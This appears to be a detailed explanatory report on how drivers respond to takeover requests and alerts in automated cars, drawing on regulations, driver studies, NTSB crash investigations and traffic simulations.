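| After at least 10 s | Switch on the hazard lights and start to stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Once stopped | Switch the automation off and stay still until someone drives away manually |

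At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in ten seconds and needs at least another 160 m to stop if it brakes at no more than 4 m/s². For a predictable event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop beforehand. For an unexpected event, such as a fallen load, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The car must still brake for obstacles while it waits for the driver. After a severe fault, it may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

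The ten unready drivers in the example would therefore not necessarily crash. Eight could take over while the car was slowing down, and the car would stop for the other two. A driver who takes over after three seconds without understanding the scene could be in more danger, because the automation switches off and the car may not switch to another system that steers or controls speed, although AEB stays available.

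The regulation partly guards against such hasty takeovers. During a takeover request, putting a hand on the wheel ends the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or mirrors. But someone who has just looked up may not yet have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. A driver who is holding the wheel can also end the automation by braking.

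The car must also check that the driver is available before it issues any takeover request. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car could drive for 55 seconds before starting to stop, even if it waits only the minimum ten seconds after the request. This is much less dangerous than sleeping for 55 seconds in a partially automated car. The danger is greatest if the automation reaches a limit of what it can handle during that time.

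### Stopping in a traffic lane

The car has to stop where it can reduce the risk most, which may be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. Stopping in lane keeps the occupants from travelling on with nobody able to drive, but it puts people behind at risk because they have to avoid a stationary car, and the occupants may still be hit from behind. The danger is probably smaller in a slow traffic jam than on a fast, open motorway, which helps explain why the rules require the ability to change lanes only above 60 km/h. Even a car with that ability must stop in its lane if traffic or a fault makes moving over too dangerous.

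Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimum-risk condition is the least dangerous state available, which may still be unsafe. They found little in regulations about how a stopped car should rejoin traffic or leave the road. They focus on remote operators, who may have to judge the scene from incomplete data. In a conditionally automated car, the driver is the obvious person to move the stopped car, but may be asleep or ill.

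Research on driverless vehicles raises the same objection. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions the assumption that a vehicle becomes safer by moving less. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle can't minimise risk if it stops without analysing its surroundings.

Stopping in lane is clearly better than letting a car continue with an unconscious driver and failing automation, but worse than a competent takeover. If stops are frequent, even a small risk per stop could cause many crashes. For example, if a million cars each issued 100 requests a year and drivers missed one in 1,000, there would be 100,000 automatic stops a year. Cars that can reach the roadside would reduce that risk. According to News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Subaru showed a prototype in October 2026 that does this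 when the driver is incapacitated, and it plans to sell the system by the late 2020s.

### Conditional automation on sale

Few people have used conditional automation in their own cars, and the two best-known systems are disappearing. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, and BMW introduced Personal Pilot in 2024. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW removed it from the 7 Series in 2026 because it offered customers limited benefit and demand was weak. Mercedes is also phasing out its system, but WardsAuto reports that it is developing a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

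These reasons are commercial, so the withdrawals don't show that owners responded badly to requests. Figures on how often owners missed a request are hard to find. S&P Global (2026) mentions that the systems regularly deactivated, which may have given owners frequent practice at taking over. A successor that works at higher speeds and in more conditions might issue fewer requests, so its drivers would get less practice.

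China is moving in the other direction. It gave two conditionally automated models limited approval in 2025, and *China's L3 autonomous driving adoption tipped to top 35% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that trials are expanding. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that, from July 2027, a mandatory standard will require such cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and will set rules for when and how the cars minimise risk. A draft traffic law would also make the carmaker liable while the automation is active, according to *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026). The exact moment of takeover would then matter for liability as well as for safety.

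Better data may come from rules that UN delegates adopted in June 2026, which require manufacturers to monitor and report how automated vehicles perform in real traffic (UN News, 2026). Britain has separately proposed that manufacturers report critical incidents under Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). Measuring late responses would require reports on every takeover request, including how quickly and how well the driver responded. Reports of critical incidents alone could miss a driver who took 20 seconds to respond on an empty road.

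## Drivers who overrule the automation unprompted

Drivers often take control without being prompted. They brake for a red light that the system can't handle, press the accelerator when the car slows for no clear reason, or steer away from a lane they don't want. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from ordinary driving that this happens about once every four miles. Such an override makes the trip safer if the driver's judgment of the situation is better than the system's, and more dangerous if the system was correct.

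### Why drivers step in

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, studied 17 Porsche employees who each commuted for a week in a car that controlled its speed but not its steering. The system followed the speed limit, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, drivers used a phone to record what they had done and why. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or about once every 1.7 minutes.

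| Reason | Share of interventions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The driver preferred a different speed or style | 53.7% | Entering a roundabout faster |
| The system could not handle the situation | 27.7% | Braking to give way |
| The car had wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% | Braking for a vehicle the car had missed |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% | Touching a control by accident |

These shares give each driver equal weight, so people with long commutes don't dominate. The rate is high partly because it includes minor adjustments. Nearly a fifth of the interventions were changes to the set speed on a straight road, which many researchers would not count as takeovers.

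In roughly four-fifths of the preference interventions, the driver sped up or put off slowing down. More than a quarter of all interventions took the car over the speed limit. Schwager and colleagues' categories don't separate drivers who were in a hurry from those who like to drive faster, so the study can't show how often haste was the reason.

The participants knew the system well, were told to use it as much as possible, and drove mainly on rural roads. Drivers in cities would probably intervene more often, because the system can't respond to red lights or give way.

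For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also had Full Self-Driving Beta, which extended partial automation to city streets. Some users took over because they expected the system to fail in bad weather or on an unusual road layout. Others took over after it misread a lane or a traffic light, because it steered jerkily or entered junctions too slowly, or because they were in a hurry.

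Users also took over when a passenger became uneasy, or when they feared the car's behaviour would embarrass them or anger other drivers. The interviews don't show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited from online Tesla communities, and 91% of the participants were men.

In the Porsche study, wrong data caused only 12% of interventions, but reports from test vehicles suggest that system errors play a larger role. According to *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023), an article from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements that manufacturers reported in California between 2014 and 2019, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. About 75% of all disengagements came from errors in how the system perceived its surroundings, located itself or controlled the car.

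The two figures measure different things because test drivers are employed to catch faults in cars still under development, while commuters are also trying to get to work. Neither source therefore shows how often owners of today's city-driving systems intervene because of an error.

### Unneeded braking and poor lane choices

In Schwager and colleagues' data, the car made two opposite errors in detecting traffic. In about half of these cases, it had missed or lost the vehicle ahead, so the driver had to brake. In the other half, it responded to an irrelevant vehicle, such as one parked at the roadside or one that had already turned off. The drivers corrected each kind of error about once an hour.

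Tesla users report "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply although the road ahead is empty. This may surprise the driver behind, and pressing the accelerator ends the danger. Overriding is clearly right here, provided that the driver has looked. Nordhoff and De Winter associate phantom braking with Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone, and suggest that it may increase rear-end collisions. Some users stopped using the automation for a while because of it.

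A driver who was looking at a phone when the braking began can't tell whether it was needed. Someone who has overridden many false slowdowns may do the same when the car has detected a real hazard. Unneeded braking could therefore cause harm later if drivers learn to override before they check, although neither study tested this.

Poor lane choices usually leave the driver more time to respond. Users told Nordhoff and De Winter that the car had entered bike, bus or parking lanes, made pointless lane changes or taken the wrong route. Drivers can correct any of these at little risk if they notice early. At a motorway fork, a driver who notices late may do better to accept the wrong road, since missing an exit adds a few minutes to the trip while swerving back across the lanes could cause a crash.

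In a simulator experiment by Zhong and colleagues, cars slowed sharply when drivers took control. The team then simulated five human-driven cars following behind, and the disturbance grew as it passed from one car to the next. An abrupt override can therefore create a risk for others even when it is justified. Still, DEKRA cites an analysis of 770 disengagements and 124 crashes in California which found that disengaging did not generally lead to a crash.

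### Cancelling valid emergency braking

In some cars, drivers can cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) by steering or pressing the accelerator. This lets them override a false activation or steer around an obstacle. But a startled driver may press the accelerator by mistake, and one who is about to overtake may already be pressing it.

If automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows a car from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² for a stationary vehicle 13 m ahead, the car stops with about a metre to spare. If the driver cancels the braking after half a second, the car hits the vehicle at 36 km/h, or faster if it accelerates. PARTS found that AEB roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, and a driver who cancels valid braking loses that protection.

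Crash recorders give only a rough idea of how often drivers overrule the automation. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt examined data from 150 Hondas that crashed in the United States between 2017 and 2021 (*EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*). Automatic emergency braking was on in 149, but it activated in only three during the five seconds before the crash. Even if all three drivers had cancelled it, that would be only 2% of the crashes.

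The true share could be higher. The recorder takes a reading every half second, so it could miss braking that a driver cancelled at once. It would also show no activation if the driver's acceleration had stopped the system from braking at all. Because the 150 crashes included types that AEB can't prevent, the share among those it can prevent could be higher still. The recorders also log accelerator position, so researchers could count overrides directly in a larger sample.

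*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) collected data from 1,021 Cadillacs over nearly 12 million miles. It identified 370 events in which a car travelling at 10 mph or more either braked by itself or strengthened the driver's braking for at least 0.16 seconds. In 101 of these, the car was accelerating when the system intervened, perhaps because the driver's foot was on the accelerator.

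When those accelerating cars braked automatically, they lost less than 1 mph on average. Some drivers may have cancelled the braking, but it would also have ended quickly if the danger had passed or had never existed. Flannagan and colleagues did not count overrides and had no video to distinguish between these explanations.

The notable events occurred about once every 32,000 miles, and 65% of the cars had none during the study. Such events are too rare for most drivers to learn from them when to trust emergency braking. If drivers have a habit of pressing the accelerator to override unneeded braking, they more likely learned it from adaptive cruise control, which makes mistakes far more often.

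Making AEB easier to cancel could reduce unnecessary braking but make some crashes more severe. *Analyzing the override strategy for collision avoidance functions*, a study of driver behaviour during overrides, proposes a method that would let drivers cancel unwanted emergency braking half a second sooner on average. Braking at 8 m/s² for half a second slows a car by 14 km/h. The method would prevent that slowdown when the braking is false, but if it also responded that much sooner to a mistaken press of the accelerator, the car would hit a real obstacle 14 km/h faster.

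### Steering that switches the automation off

Some drivers overrule the automation without realising it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes Tesla crashes in which the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently by accident. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

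NHTSA found 111 of these crashes among the 467 relevant to its investigation of Autopilot. None of the 111 was fatal. Among the 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver could have seen, 13 collisions with people or vehicles were fatal. The figures don't show how risky an accidental override is, because nobody counted the overrides that ended safely. The figures also predate the software recall of December 2023.

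The two kinds of crash may share a cause. According to NHTSA, Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its lane centring when drivers adjusted the wheel, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), the owner survey mentioned earlier, provides some evidence for this. Tesla and General Motors systems stopped lane centring when the driver steered, while Ford and Nissan systems left it on. Owners watched videos of a car like their own passing a pickup with a trailer. In one video the pickup drove close to the lane line, and in another it first weaved in and out of its lane.

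Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 29% more likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane when passing the weaving pickup. The earlier finding that they were up to 48% less likely to expect to drive hands-free also comes from the video of the pickup, and the true difference could be between 22% and 67%. The gap was small in absolute terms, because only about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would drive hands-free past the pickup.

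The steering estimate adjusts for what owners said they would do without automation, and the hands estimate adjusts for how often they usually drove hands-free. These adjustments make it less likely that the results merely reflect more cautious people buying certain cars. According to IIHS, one plausible reason for the difference is that drivers dislike having to reactivate a system every time they steer.

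Automation may also make drivers of all four makes less willing to stay behind the weaving pickup. With the system on, 6% to 13% of drivers, depending on the make, said they would brake and stay behind it, while 11% to 19% said they would stay behind it without the system. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but the trouble of reactivating the system could again be part of the reason, because braking switches off all four systems.

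The argument for switching lane centring off completely when drivers steer is that they then know who is steering, whereas they may be surprised if it stays on and turns the wheel. But most Tesla and General Motors owners in the survey wrongly believed that their system stayed on while they steered, and the drivers in the NHTSA crashes seem not to have noticed that it had switched off. IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* recommends shared steering, partly because drivers may stop correcting the system if they expect it to switch off when they do.

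### Mishaps that people don't see coming

A driver can correct the automation only after noticing that something is wrong. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) studied 277 clips that drivers had posted online of small mishaps such as swerving, sudden braking and running a red light. Risky lane changes and wrong turns made up 43% of the clips, and unstable lane keeping another 31%.

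Xiang and colleagues ended some clips 0.4 seconds before the mishap and showed them to people recruited online. Viewers expected something to go wrong in only 61 of 189 responses. The researchers summarise this as two-thirds of drivers failing to recognise the risk, but the participants were watching short videos, so they could not feel the car move and had nothing at stake. However, a driver who had been supervising for an hour might be less alert than they were.

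Every clip led to a mishap, so the study can't show how often viewers would wrongly expect one. Most drivers would also have too little time to prevent a mishap if they recognised the problem only 0.4 seconds ahead. The result suggests that many mishaps give little visible warning, which limits how much unprompted overrides can improve safety.

Viewers' ratings of risk depended more on how bad a mishap would be than on how likely it was. Drivers who judge risk this way may not intervene when a car wobbles slightly, even if it wobbles often. The car's display could help, because viewers rated a mishap as more likely when the display showed the car misreading the lane lines (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than when it looked normal (3.9).

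### Automation that drives like its user

If drivers intervene mainly because they dislike how the car drives, carmakers could make it drive more as they would. Zhong and colleagues base their proposal on a model in which distrust builds up until the driver takes over:

*E*(now) = *E*(a moment ago) + *d·U* + random variation

*E* is the driver's accumulated distrust, and *U* is the difference between how the car drives and how the driver would have driven. *U* combines the gap to the vehicle ahead, the relative speed and how late the driver expects to arrive. *d* is how strongly the driver reacts to *U*. The driver takes over when *E* passes a personal threshold.

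Suppose the threshold is 50, *d* is 1 and *U* is 0.5, and *E* starts at zero and updates ten times a second. Without the random variation, the driver takes over after 10 seconds. If the car drives more like the driver would and *U* falls to 0.25, the takeover comes after 20 seconds. By then the traffic may have changed and the driver may no longer want to intervene.

The team fitted the model to data from a simulator, where 48 people drove past roadworks and could earn a bonus for arriving safely and on time. Drivers took over in 34 of the 48 automated drives analysed. Zhong and colleagues then trained a controller by trial and error, rewarding it for driving like a person and for smoothing out traffic, and penalising it for collisions and speeding. In 2,000 simulated drives, the new controller led to over 12% fewer interventions than the simulator's original controller, and 30% fewer than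 a controller based on data from real automated cars.

The comparison gives the new controller an advantage, because the simulated drivers took over according to the same model that the team had used to train it. Real drivers may take over for other reasons. It is also unclear whether people want a car that drives as they do. Schwager and colleagues cite some studies in which aggressive drivers preferred a similarly aggressive car, and others in which they preferred a cautious one.

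A car that imitates its driver could also pick up dangerous habits. One that had learned from the Porsche commuters would often exceed the speed limit. A fixed cap like the one in Zhong and colleagues' controller would prevent this but would also bring back many of the interventions that personalisation was supposed to remove.

Carmakers have a reason to reduce interventions anyway. All 17 Porsche drivers agreed they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less, and those who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. But fewer interventions could also mean that drivers are supervising less. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing interventions may affect safety, but say their method targets only unnecessary ones. Their model can't identify those, however, because *U* measures differences in driving style and doesn't measure whether the driver had seen a hazard.

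Schwager and colleagues calculate from the Porsche data that perfect data and a perfectly personalised system would remove 66% of interventions, leaving about one every five minutes. Situations the system can't handle, such as red lights and giving way, would then account for about 80% of the remaining interventions, up from 28%. Missing an intervention would therefore usually be more serious, and drivers who became used to leaving the car alone could be slower to notice a red light.

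Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Mueller and colleagues describe one view that a competent system lulls drivers into treating it as self-driving, and another that a reliable system is easier to supervise because it is easier to predict. They suggest that shared steering could satisfy both sides, because the driver would take part regularly without having to switch the system off. However, there is little steering to share on long straight roads.

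## What crash records show about disregarded alerts

Investigators can sometimes work out which alerts a car gave shortly before a crash and what the driver did after each one. The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. The table covers four fatal crashes the NTSB investigated, all with partial automation on.

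| Crash | Attention reminders | Driver's response | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Seven in 37 minutes | Brief touches of the wheel | None |
| Mountain View, 2018 | None when the car left its lane | – | None |
| San Antonio, 2024 | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | Brief looks at the road | None known |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | 26 seconds before impact | Eyes back on the road within 3 seconds | In the last 0.2 seconds, if at all |

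None of the four drivers is known to have ignored a collision warning that came early enough to help. The three who received reminders did enough to meet the car's requirements, but then failed to watch the road.

The estimates below of whether a driver could have stopped assume 1.5 seconds to start braking and then hard braking at 8 m/s².

### Williston, 2016

A truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and its driver died. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. It reminded the driver seven times to hold the wheel, and six of these reminders escalated to a chime. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel also seven times, for 25 seconds in total, so the driver seems to have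 answered each reminder with a short touch and then let go.

The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic.

The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. A witness saw the car come over a rise before the truck began to turn, so the danger was not clear for all of that time. But a Tesla driver who noticed the truck crossing 3.6 seconds before the impact could still have stopped. The truck driver should have given way, and the NTSB blamed the crash on both drivers.

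Better compliance with the reminders might not have saved the driver, because the car asked only for hands on the wheel.

### Mountain View, 2018

A Tesla Model X on a motorway in Mountain View, California, steered itself out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's data.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | The car followed another vehicle at about 65 mph |
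| 5.9 s | Autopilot steered left, into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit |
| 3.9 s | The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and sped up towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 s | The car hit a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph |

The car gave no alert when it left the lane and no collision warning afterwards. It detected no hands on the wheel from the moment it steered left. The driver, who died, did not brake or steer, most likely because they were distracted by a game on a phone. A driver who looked up 3.9 seconds before the impact could have stopped with about 18 m to spare.

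This driver failed to supervise the system but did not disregard an alert, because the system gave none about the hazard. The harm from inattention also depends partly on the road. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion, which another crash had damaged 11 days earlier.

### San Antonio, 2024

A Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at night, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 75 mph in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the car gave two visual and audible alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. The Ford's driver later did not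 remember any alerts.

The second alert did not escalate, so the driver must have looked up long enough to clear it. In the last five seconds, the driver looked three times at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. These glances lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each one the driver looked at the road for only 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, respectively. Even a 0.2-second look restarted the car's five-second timer, so the car recorded the driver as attentive and gave no further alert.

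Of the four crashes, this is the one that full compliance with an alert would most clearly have prevented. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver who kept watching the road after the second alert would have had almost six seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. It is hard to tell at night that a vehicle ahead has stopped, but the driver of an earlier car saw the Honda in time to change lanes.

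A stricter system might also have helped. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, a car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds in any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

### Philadelphia, 2024

Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The car gave its only recorded alert 26 seconds before the impact. The driver complied, and three seconds after the alert the car recorded her eyes as back on the road.

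The car also recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds. But a picture its camera took two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a driver in the same position in a similar car and found that the system could not distinguish looking at a phone there from looking at the road.

The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the log does not show whether the warning sounded. The car travelled about 6 m in that time, so no driver could have avoided the crash by responding to the warning.

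Alcohol makes it harder to say what a better reminder would have achieved. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL; the legal limit is 0.08. An AP story in Newsday reported in March 2026 that she was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial date set. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of her and may have blocked her view of them until late. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had time to react.

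### Why the Fords did not warn earlier

Ford accepted some missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has not detected moving, because it might misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. Ford also told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of automatic braking to recognise a stopped vehicle at night at such speeds.

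The driver's attention was therefore the main protection against the hazard that the car was least able to detect. The evidence that no collision warning sounded is weaker for San Antonio than for Philadelphia, because the module that records these warnings saved no data from the San Antonio crash.

### Larger sets of crashes

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. For its 2024 analysis, it had far more crashes to study.

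The 211 crashes in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard are evidence of inattention, but not necessarily of disregarded alerts. Autopilot's reminders depended on the driver's hands, not eyes, so a driver could look away without getting one.

NHTSA has since turned to other manufacturers as well. It has three investigations open into BlueCruise, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson.

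Since July 2021, NHTSA has also required manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had submitted 35, and nine manufacturers had each submitted fewer than ten.

These counts don't show that Teslas crash more often. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data its cars send automatically. Ford's cars sent no signal to the company when an airbag deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Partial automation is also common in other makes. PARTS found lane centring in 54% of 2023 models from nine large manufacturers, excluding Tesla.

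### Near misses in ordinary driving

Naturalistic studies avoid some of these reporting problems because they record every trip. Safe Home Alabama's *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) summarises one in which 50 people drove their own partially automated cars for a year. The researchers found 235 safety-critical events, and the automation was in use during 47 (20%) of them.

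Whether 20% is high depends on how much of the driving was automated. If *s* is the share of driving with the automation on, then the rate of events with it on, relative to the rate with it off, is

(47/188) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

| Share of driving with the automation on | Rate of events compared with manual driving |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 times as high |
| 20% | The same |
| 40% | 0.38 times as high |

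The same 47 events could therefore mean that automation more than doubles the risk or cuts it by more than half. Even if we knew *s*, the comparison would be rough because people tend to use automation on motorways, where conflicts are rarer.

Drivers were misusing the automation in 57% of the 47 events, for example by doing something else, letting go of the wheel or using it off the motorway. This figure also needs to be compared with how often drivers misuse the automation overall. If they misused it during 57% of all automated driving, misuse would be no more common before an event than at other times. If they misused it during only 30%, events would be about three times as likely during misuse as during proper use.

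In about six of the 47 events (13%), the system neither reacted nor warned the driver. The system may have handled some of the other 41 by braking or steering, so they can't all be assumed to be cases where the driver disregarded a warning.

### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Insurance researchers can compare groups of cars, including those that never crash. A 2024 study by Cicchino for IIHS, cited by the NTSB, compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, Cicchino found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation and concluded that the technology is mainly a convenience.

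This is the best evidence here on partial automation's overall effect, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm while the system is on. Suppose that only a tenth of a car's crashes would happen in the kind of driving for which people use the automation. If the automation prevented a fifth of those crashes, or drivers' inattention increased them by a fifth, the car's total would change by only 2%, which would be very hard to detect.

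The result also combines two effects that could cancel out. Steady steering and following distances may prevent some crashes, while drivers who look away may cause others. Disregarded reminders could therefore cause substantial harm even if the net effect were zero. The cars were also early examples, from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer hands-free systems could perform better or worse.

### Why these records give no rate for disregard

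Chinese regulators are considering tighter oversight after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). In the survey, 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Crash records can't yet confirm or refute their opinion.

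Investigators don't choose crashes at random. The NTSB took up the Williston crash after NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's automation. It learned of the Philadelphia crash when a police officer asked whether it had experience with BlueCruise. A similar crash in which nobody suspected the automation would probably not have reached the NTSB.

Alerts that aren't followed by a crash also usually leave no public record. In both BlueCruise crashes, the driver had received an alert in the last 30 seconds, but without knowing how often BlueCruise issues alerts, nobody can say whether they are unusually common before crashes. In the month-long Autopilot study, drivers received a reminder about every three miles, so at 75 mph about a fifth of all 30-second periods would contain one. BlueCruise's rate could be very different because it monitors the driver's eyes instead of the hands.

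Mileage is often missing as well. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2026, after judging NHTSA's response unacceptable.

Finally, manufacturers control most of the data. Only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the Williston car's records, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to find out whether BlueCruise was on in the two 2024 crashes. Investigators know when the attention alerts came in the Ford crashes only because both cars belonged to a limited, randomly chosen group that sent such data to Ford. For most other Fords, the surviving record of the driver's gaze would have covered only the last five seconds, and investigators would have seen no sign that the Philadelphia driver received a reminder.

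### What manufacturers say

Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. Ford also pointed out that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol, and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

The NTSB criticised the design but did not identify a broken part as the cause of either crash. It objected that a brief look could restart the timer and that drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic braking switched off. It also found that Ford's speed control lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. Alcohol may explain much of the Philadelphia driver's behaviour, but the police found no sign of intoxication in the San Antonio driver.

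Tesla responded to the Williston findings by saying that Autopilot is not a fully self-driving technology and that drivers need to remain attentive. This is correct, but it doesn't address how well the car detected inattentive drivers. By then, Tesla had changed its software to remind drivers sooner and to lock them out of Autopilot after repeated warnings.

Tesla also publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes, with and without Autopilot. These figures include mileage, which most crash records lack, but they can mislead if the two kinds of driving happen on different roads. Suppose that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2 times on other roads, and that automation changes neither rate. If 90% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the overall rates are 0.65 with automation and 1.55 without. The rate with automation is 58% lower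 only because more of the automated miles are on motorways.

A fair comparison would therefore have to match road type, time of day, car age and type of driver. It would also have to count crashes just after the automation switches off, since the driver may take over too late.

### Data for a proper estimate

To compare alerts that drivers responded to with those they didn't in similar situations, researchers would need records of ordinary driving as well as crashes. For each alert, the records should show when and why it began, where the driver was looking, what the driver did next, and the speed and traffic at the time.

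Researchers could also compare the last 30 seconds before each crash with other 30-second periods when the same person was driving on the same kind of road with the automation on. If unanswered or barely answered alerts were much more common before crashes, that would be good evidence that they are a sign of danger. Comparing drivers with themselves would also keep lasting differences between careful and careless drivers from affecting the result, although a driver who was drunk or unusually tired on the day of the crash could still distort it.

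Ford already collects part of what such a study needs. In its random sample of cars, the system sends a record whenever the driver monitor's status changes. Each record gives the time, speed, mileage, alert status and whether the driver's eyes are on the road. It doesn't show where a driver who looks away from the road is looking, or what is ahead of the car. Researchers would have to link the records to crash reports and to data from the car's other sensors.

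The sample would have to be very large. The drivers in the Autopilot study covered about 12,000 miles with the automation on. If there is one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, researchers would need about 40 such studies to expect a single crash, and around 150 million miles to expect 300. Only manufacturers have data on that scale, so regulators would have to require them to share it or give independent researchers access.

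In the United States, NHTSA has extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds before a crash to 20, but it does not require them to record data on automation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding such data. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB now wants American recorders to store driver alerts, which would make it much easier to tell an ignored reminder from a hazard that the car never detected. But crash recorders save data only around a crash or a similar event, so regulators would still need a separate sample of uneventful driving to calculate a rate.

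## Simulated traffic in which only some drivers follow advice

Researchers can use traffic simulations to study safety without waiting for real crashes. They can run the same traffic twice and change only how well drivers follow advice. Simple rules set how closely each simulated car follows the one ahead and when it changes lanes. Researchers add a rule for how the driver responds to advice, and the results can depend heavily on that rule.

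### Ways to represent disregard

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Some drivers ignore the advice | 30% of cars keep their usual speed |
| Drivers miss the advised speed | A driver stays 10 km/h above it |
| Drivers respond late | A driver slows down four seconds after the advice changes |
| The chance of complying varies | A driver complies less often after bad advice |

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, give deliberate and unintended deviations separate terms. At time *t*, their simulated driver aims for

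speed(*t*) = advice(*t* − *σ*) + *m* + *k*

where

- *σ* is the reaction delay, which is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds
- *m* is a deliberate offset, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from −7.5 to +7.5 m/s, in steps of 2.5
- *k* is a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

If the advice rises from 8 to 10 m/s, a driver with a four-second delay and an offset of −2.5 m/s keeps aiming for 5.5 m/s for four seconds and then aims for 7.5 m/s, plus or minus the random error.

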